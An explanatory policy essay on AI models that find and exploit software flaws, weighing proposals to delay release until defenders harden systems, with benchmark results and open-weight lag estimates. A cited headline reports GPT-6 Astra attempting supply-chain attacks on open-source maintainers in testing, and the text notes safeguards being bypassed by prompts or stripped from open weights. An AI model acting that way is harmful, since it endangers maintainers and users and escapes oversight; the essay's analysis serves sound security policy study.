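# Hardening the world as a precondition for deploying highly capable AI

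## Software flaws, repairs and AI models that can find both

Some proposals in AI governance call for hardening computer systems before developers broadly release AI models that can break into them. Hardening means making a system harder to break into or limiting the damage of a break-in, for example by repairing a flaw or disconnecting a machine from the internet. Some supporters want the people who secure software to have the strongest models before the public does. Others want broad release to wait until critical systems reach a stated level of security. Some critics doubt that hardening can keep up with the models, and others think restricting access leaves most defenders worse off.

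The question became practical in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing. To follow the argument since then, readers need a little computer security vocabulary and a fair idea of what the models can do.

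### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability.

Suppose a programmer is writing a database server that stores a company's customer records and answers requests for them. One line copies an incoming name into a stretch of memory with room for 64 characters, but the programmer forgets to check the name's length. Ordinary names fit, so the tests pass, the product ships, and the flaw can go unnoticed for years. A longer name would overwrite whatever is next in memory, an error called a buffer overflow. Often this would crash the program. In worse cases, an outsider who chose the input carefully could make the machine run their own commands.

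A flaw is a zero-day as long as the software's maintainers do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out that attackers prize zero-days because no patch exists, so an attacker can expect any target running the software to be vulnerable.

A criminal or an intelligence service that finds a flaw may keep it secret and use it. A finder who wants it repaired will usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to the maintainers and publishing it after a fix or an agreed period, commonly 90 days. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models on offensive security tasks, describes a real case in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. During Irregular's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model discovered a memory-corruption flaw in a widely deployed open-source database. The flaw was present in several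 release lines, including the newest. Anyone with network access to a vulnerable server could have used it to run commands there and read the data. Irregular is disclosing its findings to the responsible parties and has published only a general description, because vulnerable copies may still be running.

The maintainers now write a patch. In the invented example it is a single check on length, but they must also make sure it breaks nothing else. The patch protects a machine only once it is installed. Publishing it also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see which lines changed. The flaw is now an N-day, a vulnerability that is public but not yet repaired on every machine, where N stands for the number of days since disclosure. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its installation on a given machine. It may last a night for a phone that updates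 itself and years for a controller in a water plant. In an open-source project the gap can begin before any announcement, because the corrected line often appears first in a public repository.

A flaw is therefore discovered once and repaired once in the source code, but each machine that runs the software is repaired on its own date. So far, AI has most visibly sped up the early stages. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that big vendors now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October 2026 alone.

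### Why one skill serves attack and defence

Code that looks dangerous often turns out to be harmless. Another part of the program may already check the input's length, or outsiders may be unable to reach the faulty line. Maintainers who receive a hundred reports must work out which ones matter, and a false report takes nearly as much of their time as a true one. The most convincing evidence is a demonstration that uses the flaw to make the program do something forbidden, but such a demonstration is an exploit, or a good part of one.

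Skill at writing exploits also makes a model more useful to defenders, because the model can check whether a suspected flaw is real. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview by the research group Epoch AI, gives this as part of the reason some users noticed a low rate of false alarms. Two companies with early access, Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, found that the model could chain several minor flaws into one serious attack. That told them which minor flaws to repair first, though the same information would help an attacker.

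OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques, and concludes that neither restricting knowledge nor vetting users is enough alone. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, likewise notes that finding flaws is useful to developers but that malicious actors can use the results too.

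Attackers and defenders need only partly the same skills. A crash is often enough to persuade a maintainer that a flaw needs fixing, but an attacker usually needs control of the machine, which can take much more work. AI benchmarks reflect this difference. CyberGym counts a success when the model crashes a program through a known flaw, while ExploitGym requires the model to get its own code to run. Attackers may also need to stay hidden, which is of little use in repairing code, and defenders need to write patches that keep everything else working. AI developers therefore have some ability to help one side more than the other, though less than in fields where the harmful knowledge has few legitimate uses.

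None of this settles whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. He concluded that the field has too many facets for a single answer.

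### How large the step of April 2026 was

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI assessed the two skills separately, and the quality of the evidence differed greatly between them.

To measure exploitation, the group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the linear trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, and the size of the lead is much less certain than its existence. The earlier dispute arose partly because some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to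 GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's participants received a stronger one. Several older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, with good models all scoring near the maximum, so they could not show a gap between two strong models. Only one of the index's benchmarks explicitly concerns defence, so the index mainly measures how well models attack and gives very little evidence of how well they repair flaws.

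Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it argued from results in the field, which at first sight look decisive. Across 21 notable organisations, newly catalogued vulnerabilities of high or critical severity exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite human researchers, although it found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks judged that less than three weeks of work with frontier models matched a year of its usual penetration testing.

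But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and a company that spends far more on searching will find more flaws even with an older model. The security startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though this evidence is weaker than it sounds because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a million lines of code. Stronger evidence comes from curl, a library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one more low-severity vulnerability, along with four false positives, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more than earlier tools had.

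Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its practical advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear. It found that defenders would benefit mostly from fewer false alarms and better ranking of the model's findings. That seems right on the evidence available in June. If older and cheaper models could already find many of the flaws, withholding one new model protects less than it appears to, at least where discovery is the hard part. Restriction is more useful where the difficulty lies in writing the exploit. People in the field now use "Mythos-class" for models about as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

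### What models can do at the end of 2026

The seven-month lead soon became outdated as a description of the frontier. In June, ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, was one of the new benchmarks hard enough to separate Mythos Preview from its rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, and Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra was also the first model to reach "Critical", the level above "High" on OpenAI's scale of cyber capability. Even a High rating required a model that could write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give real help with complex and stealthy intrusions.

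Anthropic said Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were the strongest models in cybersecurity it had released at the time. It has since released newer versions of both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, independently tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small and weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path built in for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

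Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before.

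AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the refusals, filters and monitoring that block misuse, so a member of the public would not get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may matter more than the setup error. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in almost everything except evasion, where they scored 52% and 51% respectively. A company that watches its network closely may therefore be a harder target than Zero Energy was.

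Irregular's main test used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. The labels are predictions of difficulty, which presumably explains why both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite", and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This is the most encouraging result for hardening in the recent tests, but it describes one model from September, and Irregular does not spell out what full hardening consisted of.

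AI models are still less consistent at finding software flaws than at exploiting them. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen. Nine frontier models all did well at finding a planted flaw, but all scored zero on a real, unseen one in a large production library. A single flaw is weak evidence of a general limit, and GPT-6 Astra has since found several zero-days in widely used products. The best models seem to find serious unknown flaws often enough to matter but still miss many, so a scan that finds nothing does not prove that a system is safe.

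### Four ways to make a model available

When people argue over "releasing" such a model, they may have any of four arrangements in mind.

The first is internal use, in which only the developer's staff and systems run the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) treats this as a deployment in its own right and covers it in a separate section. A capability can exist for weeks or months at this stage before outsiders learn of it.

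With vetted access, the developer offers the model to people or organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. For example, OpenAI trained *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced on 5 November 2026, to find and validate exploitable flaws, and offers it to trusted defenders.

With general release, any customer can use the model through the developer's service, normally with safeguards. The model may be the same one that vetted users get. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. The danger of a general release therefore depends heavily on how well the safeguards hold.

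Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make it work. Users don't have to go through the developer to use the model, and they can train its safeguards away.

A developer can reverse the first three by shutting down an internal system, ending a partner's access or switching off a public service. This has happened to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page carries an earlier notice that access to the model "has been restored". According to the blogger Qiaeru (2026), the US government cut off both Fable and Mythos in June and let Fable return in July. Withdrawal stops further use but does not remove exploits already written with the model, and a thief who had copied the parameters would keep them.

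Once a developer releases open weights, it cannot recall them or switch off the copies on other people's machines, whatever it later learns about the model. Attackers already use open models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC traced the falling cost of AI-assisted attacks since September largely to freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Those resellers sell access to models that developers host themselves, so even a release that the developer can reverse gives attackers some access while it lasts.

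## What is proposed, and the premises it needs

Two proposals would have developers delay the general release of Mythos-class models to protect computer security, because a release can't be fully undone. One would give defenders access first. The other demands much more, since developers would have to wait until systems are hardened. People often confuse the two.

### Going first and waiting

The defenders-first proposal is that vetted defenders should get a dangerous capability before the general public does. It concerns only the order of access, so a developer that gives its model to a browser maker in April and to everyone else in July has followed it, regardless of how secure browsers are by July.

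Under the wait-until-hardened proposal, developers would not broadly release highly capable AI until named systems reach a stated level of security. A complete version specifies the systems, the measure of security, the required level and who decides whether it has been met. An invented example is "no general release until the national cyber agency confirms that 95% of internet-connected controllers in water plants have no known critical flaw". The public would wait however long that took, even if it were three years. A call to give the world time to prepare commits a developer to very little if it includes none of these details.

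The proposals complement each other, because vetted defenders would do much of the hardening, but a person can support one without the other. Someone might favour giving defenders 90 days of early access, followed by general release on a fixed date. Someone else might want the company to keep its newest model internal while defenders work with older ones, which is more plausible if, as Epoch AI suspected, older models can already find many of the flaws.

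Four other positions get mixed up with these two:

| Position | Condition for general release | Users in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders-first | Vetted defenders have had the model for a while | Vetted defenders |
| Wait-until-hardened | Named systems have reached a stated level of security | Usually vetted defenders |
| Safeguards-first | Refusals, filters and monitoring block misuse well enough | Whomever the developer trusts |
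| Nonproliferation | None; the dangerous capability stays restricted indefinitely | Approved users |
| General pause | Developers stop building stronger models until the pause ends | Nobody, for models not yet built |
| Adaptation alone | None; society prepares while developers release as they choose | Everyone |

Safeguards-first release is the easiest to mistake for waiting until the world is hardened, since supporters of both would say "not until it is safe". In the water controller example, a safeguards condition lets the developer release the model once its filters reliably stop it from being used to attack the controllers, even if every controller still has its flaw. Under a hardening condition, the developer can release the model once the utilities have fixed the controllers and, on a strict reading, even if the filters are poor.

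The two kinds of protection also fail in different ways. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons not to rely on safeguards alone. Some developers will ship models without them, users can cheaply strip them from downloaded models, clever prompts get around them, and thieves may steal the model. A repaired controller resists an attacker in all of those cases, whichever company's model the attacker has. But repairing it doesn't prevent other dangerous uses of the same model, such as in biology.

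### Where the ideas come from

The basic idea long predates AI models that can write exploits. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive.

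One of Bostrom's scenarios is an early version of wait-until-hardened. In it, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a huge range of structures atom by atom. It is far easier to use the assembler to make destructive self-copying devices than to make a defence against them. The plans may already be online, and other laboratories are close behind. Bostrom concluded that the only option was to stop the assembler from spreading until reliable countermeasures were in place. This would take thorough monitoring and, as a last resort, force against a country that refused to join.

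Bostrom could justify such drastic enforcement because a single release might destroy the biosphere. Most software attacks do far less damage, and their victims can often rebuild, so it is much harder to justify forcing every developer to wait for hardened software. But if the wait is voluntary, unwilling developers can go ahead anyway, which Bostrom's enforcement was meant to prevent.

OpenAI tried a mild form of delay in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it worried people might misuse. It published the model in four sizes over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the stages left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The public got each size as it came out, so staging by size is not quite defenders-first.

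By the final stage OpenAI had measured one defence, a detector that caught about 95% of the text written by the largest model. The company judged this not accurate enough for the detector to be used on its own, but released the model anyway. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and readers found the largest version's output only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, at 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Lohn works, records that several outside researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, and that one of them announced a plan to publish the copy.

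Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants defensive technology to come first, as Bostrom does, but distrusts anyone who would control the order of development. He first made the case in a late 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), defines the position as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin argues that people should build technologies that favour defenders without giving more power to a central authority, because central authorities are often a source of risk themselves. He also thinks slowing down is unstable, since whoever cheats most gets ahead. Defensive acceleration thus supports hardening but fits poorly with vetted access, in which a company or a government picks the defenders.

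Some critics told Buterin that superintelligence might be only a few years off, too soon for defences to mature. One of Buterin's proposals in reply is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give every operator a reason to secure its machines without requiring developers to delay anything. If that were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years, to allow more time to prepare. Buterin argues that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. If that is even roughly right, the effort defenders make during a delay matters more than its length.

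Bernardi and colleagues separate preparation from release. They describe harm from AI as a chain: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. In an attack on a power company, the first harm might be the attacker's entry into the network and the wider effect a blackout. They define adaptation as reducing the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how they diffuse. The threat of prosecution can deter the attacker, a better-secured network can keep the attacker out, and spare equipment can shorten the blackout. Staged release is not adaptation, because it changes diffusion. Both hardening proposals are therefore hybrids, in which developers slow diffusion to allow time for adaptation.

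Slowing diffusion is unlikely to keep working, according to the same paper, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls over time. The paper cites an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues against a nonproliferation plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which would track advanced chips, lock down model weights and add safeguards. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but matching a fixed level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, keeps getting cheaper. To hold back a fixed skill indefinitely, the authorities would have to police smaller and smaller computers,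 so the plan would become more invasive and less effective over time.

Toner proposes to make the most of the "adaptation buffer", the limited time between when defenders learn what attackers will soon be able to do and when attackers can do it. With good forecasting, the buffer can start before the dangerous model exists. A head start is narrower, because it begins only when defenders can use the capability themselves. Much of the preparation needs no AI, such as teaching infrastructure operators what to expect and planning how to recover from large attacks. Toner accepts limited delays that lengthen the buffer, but concedes that it may still be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

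Differential access applies this thinking to AI models with cyber skills. Developers shape who can use them so that defenders gain more than attackers. They promote access to low-risk capabilities by releasing them openly or encouraging defenders to adopt them. They manage access to riskier ones through tiers, with fuller use for people and organisations they trust more. For the most dangerous, such as a model that would give a poorly funded gang the powers of a state, they deny access by default and admit only a few carefully chosen defenders, because a complete ban would leave defenders unprepared if an attacker obtained something similar. Developers who manage access may also widen it as defenders repair flaws and security improves. This is close to a hardening condition, but it doesn't specify how secure the world must be before access widens.

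### The condition Anthropic set

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic said it had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Before releasing models of that class at scale, it wanted progress on safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It did not propose waiting until systems were hardened, and it warned that the work of defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years", while AI would advance substantially within months.

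Anthropic still held to that condition on 22 May, when it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave this as its reason for not having released a Mythos-class model, and said general release would come "once we've developed the far stronger safeguards we need". On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it again required "highly robust safeguards" and said that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built them. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, which it called a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

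In these statements, Anthropic never named a system that had to be secure first, or a share of flaws that maintainers had to repair. The choice of condition mattered, because even a fairly modest one, such as waiting until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported, would have ruled out a release on the company's May figures. By that count, it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75, though many of the reports were recent and the company expected more patches soon.

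The company's position is still coherent. If the safeguards work, a public release gives attackers little, and the developer need not wait for anyone's software to improve. Hardening then prepares for other developers' models. Anthropic warned in May that a similarly capable model without safeguards would soon make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. In 2026 Anthropic followed a defenders-first policy and made general release conditional on safeguards. But if the safeguards fail, attackers get the capability while most of the hardening remains undone. Making release wait for hardening is worthwhile only to someone who thinks such a failure is fairly likely, or who thinks that a public release helps rivals catch up.

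OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2026 are probably the best-known cases of a developer holding back a language model for fear of misuse, and neither made release depend on the security of outside systems. Anthropic did not ask governments to impose such a condition in its main June proposal either. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing of models for cybersecurity and other risks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in November the company put off training its next model to improve alignment and the security of its own model weights. Neither company offers a precedent for making release depend on outside security, though another developer may have done so.

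### Six premises

The case for holding back general release so that defenders can work runs as follows:

1. The capability will spread to attackers, whatever the first developer does.
2. Defenders have a head start, in which they can use the capability and attackers cannot.
3. During the head start, defenders can turn the capability into fewer usable flaws on the machines people actually run.
4. The gain lasts when stronger models arrive.
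5. The benefit exceeds the cost of the delay.
6. Developers who hold back are not simply overtaken by others who release.

Hardening is urgent only if the capability will spread, since otherwise a developer could keep its model locked away. The falling cost of training and the copies of GPT-2 suggest that it will spread. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. But a rival laboratory that catches up and has good safeguards has not yet given criminals the capability, so the date that matters is when attackers can use it freely.

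Attackers may get an equally good model sooner than the public record shows. An intelligence service could already have its own or could steal one, and defenders would then have no head start against that service. The head start might still be worth having against ordinary criminals.

The third premise is that defenders turn access into repairs. Because of the patch gap, those repairs have to reach machines, not just code. If defenders spent their head start producing reports that no one had time to read, the second premise would hold but the third would not.

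Whether the gain lasts is the most theoretical of the six questions. A stronger model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, and programmers keep writing code with new flaws. But a model that checks code before release can stop many flaws from reaching users, and a controller that a utility has disconnected from the internet can't be reached remotely, however capable the next model is. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders", but defenders might keep up with a temporary one if each new model gave them another head start.

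Delay prevents people from using the model for everything from medical research to ordinary programming. It also hinders defenders. After the June expansion, Glasswing covered about 200 organisations, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Most of the people the delay is supposed to protect were therefore outside the programme. They could still benefit if their suppliers sent them better software, but they were worse off if they needed the model to find their own mistakes.

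The last premise is that no rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards in the meantime. If one does so in the second month, the careful developer's restraint no longer protects anyone, though the repairs made in the first month remain.

### How much of each premise the proposals need

Defenders-first can do with weak versions of most of these premises, while wait-until-hardened needs strong versions of nearly all of them:

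| Premise | Defenders-first | Wait-until-hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Attackers will get the capability at some point | The same, but not before hardening is done |
| Head start | Long enough for some useful repairs | Long enough to reach the stated level |
| Fewer usable flaws | Some reduction, in systems that matter | The stated level, in every named system |
| Lasting gain | Useful for a while | The level still means something when release comes |
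| Benefit over cost | True of a short, fixed delay | True of a delay with no known end |
| Not overtaken | Helpful; early repairs survive a rival's release | Essential for as long as the wait lasts |

An example with invented numbers makes the difference clearer. Suppose a set of important systems contains 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders with the new model remove a tenth of the remaining ones each month. About 530 are left after six months and about 280 after a year. If the stated level is 50, reaching it takes a little over 28 months. In general, if defenders remove a share *r* each month, cutting *N* flaws to *M* takes ln(*N*/*M*) ÷ −ln(1 − *r*) months.

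In the ninth month, another company publishes an equally capable open-weight model, with about 390 flaws still remaining. Defenders-first has done much of what its supporters hoped for, since more than 600 flaws are gone. Under wait-until-hardened, the original developer must withhold its model for another 19 months, although attackers can already download a substitute and most defenders would now be better off with the best model they can get. A sensible version of the proposal would need an exit clause. But the wait would then end when a rival released an equally capable model, so the hardening condition would determine the release date only if defenders finished first.

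The example makes defenders-first look better than it is in one respect. An attacker may need only one good flaw, so removing 60% of them doesn't necessarily make a network 60% safer. An attacker will hardly notice the difference if the remaining 390 are easy to find, though each further attack takes more effort if defenders have removed the easy ones. Partial hardening may therefore achieve little until it has gone quite far, which is an argument for some kind of threshold and the best reason to prefer waiting over a fixed head start.

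The first premise is also in tension with the last. Supporters have to argue that hardening is urgent because nobody can stop the capability from spreading, but that a long wait is worthwhile because other developers will hold back too or are far behind. Both claims can be true for a few months, but they can both stay true for several years only if something restrains the other developers, such as a treaty, a law or control over chips. Waiting until the world is hardened then begins to resemble the enforced regime in Bostrom's scenario.

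Most of the rival positions come from rejecting one of the premises. Supporters of nonproliferation think governments can stop highly capable AI from spreading. Those who want a general pause tend to think any head start will be too short while the frontier keeps moving, so they want to bind everyone at once to prevent those who hold back from being overtaken. People who favour adaptation alone may accept that hardening works but still think holding back gives up too much, or that someone else will release anyway. A developer that relies on safeguards can accept all six premises as reasons for early access and still deny that the public must wait for the repairs.

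## How long the head start lasts

A head start runs from the day a given defender can first use a capability to the day a given attacker can use it freely. With Mythos Preview, the head start began on 7 April 2026 for the first members of Glasswing and in June for the organisations that joined later.

The head start ends as soon as attackers catch up, which can happen in several ways. A developer may publish an equally good open-weight model. A rival company may sell access to a closed model with poor safeguards. Someone may steal the original weights, or attackers may build better tools around a weaker model they already have.

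Rivals with closed models caught up fastest in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Today reported that on AISI's hardest narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%. But GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so its release did not necessarily end the head start.

Attackers could gain a model's capabilities even sooner by stealing it, and no benchmark would show the theft. Measured lags therefore apply mainly to ordinary criminals, most of whom have to wait for an open-weight model.

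### How far open-weight models trail

The most detailed measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It compares two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models.

One part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. Eighteen suited a technical person with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. The other part used cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. The attack on this network has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs.

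| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The estimate of 4 to 7 months is for the best open model. V4-Pro was further behind on The Last Ones, since it did worse than a model that was itself below the frontier.

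The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for short tasks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's cyber skill as on par with that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 131 days earlier. GLM-5.2's overall capability matched that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

A month later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. But it still could not write a complete browser exploit. On ExploitBench, it did not get its own code to run in any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models did so in 20 on average.

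The lag in general capabilities is about as long as the lag in cyber skills, but it has grown rather than shrunk. Epoch AI put it at three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average of four months since January 2026. Open-weight developers may be putting more effort into cyber skills than into other skills.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), has the newest figures. It measures how long before each open model's release a public closed model had reached the same general score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. By 3 December, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The lag at release is therefore the shortest it will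 be until a better open model comes out.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights after two weeks of testing with vetted partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym in Z.ai's own tests, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

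CyberGym uses known flaws, so the score reveals little about finding new ones. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, manual checks of 759 crashes confirmed only 9 zero-days.

GLM-5.3 also did well in independent tests. KrASIA reports that it ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software engineering projects, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a more relevant test, a controlled one by Epoch AI using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If a user visited a malicious page, the attacker could copy files from their computer. Because the published fixes helped the model locate the flaws, the test is better evidence of its ability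 to write exploits than of its ability to discover vulnerabilities. The open models of June and July had been weakest at writing exploits.

It is harder to say whether GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, says that it is "by all measures", but admits to not being a cyber expert. Epoch AI's cyber index leaves some room for doubt. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, count back from October, which gives a date between late March and late April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. Counting back from the release of the weights would give January or February, which would put GLM-5.3 closer to Opus 4.6.

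### Why the measures disagree

The lag depends partly on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. A small weakness matters more in a long attack because the model has to get every step right and remember what it was doing. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. But an autonomous attack on a company has to work from start to finish, so the longer lag on long tasks is probably more relevant to such attacks. A skilled criminal who uses the model for one step at a time may benefit sooner.

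Public benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it on the test questions or similar ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and Mythos Preview at 90%. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, the scores were 42% and 80%. The tests also differ in difficulty, so training on the questions may not fully explain the wider gap on PortBench. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The two main cyber benchmarks in the same assessment are public, so the true cyber lag could be longer than the four months CAISI reported.

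General capability is also an imperfect guide to cyber skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure, about equal to the best public model of late April. But it did not complete a single exploit, which put it far behind the strongest models in cyber skill.

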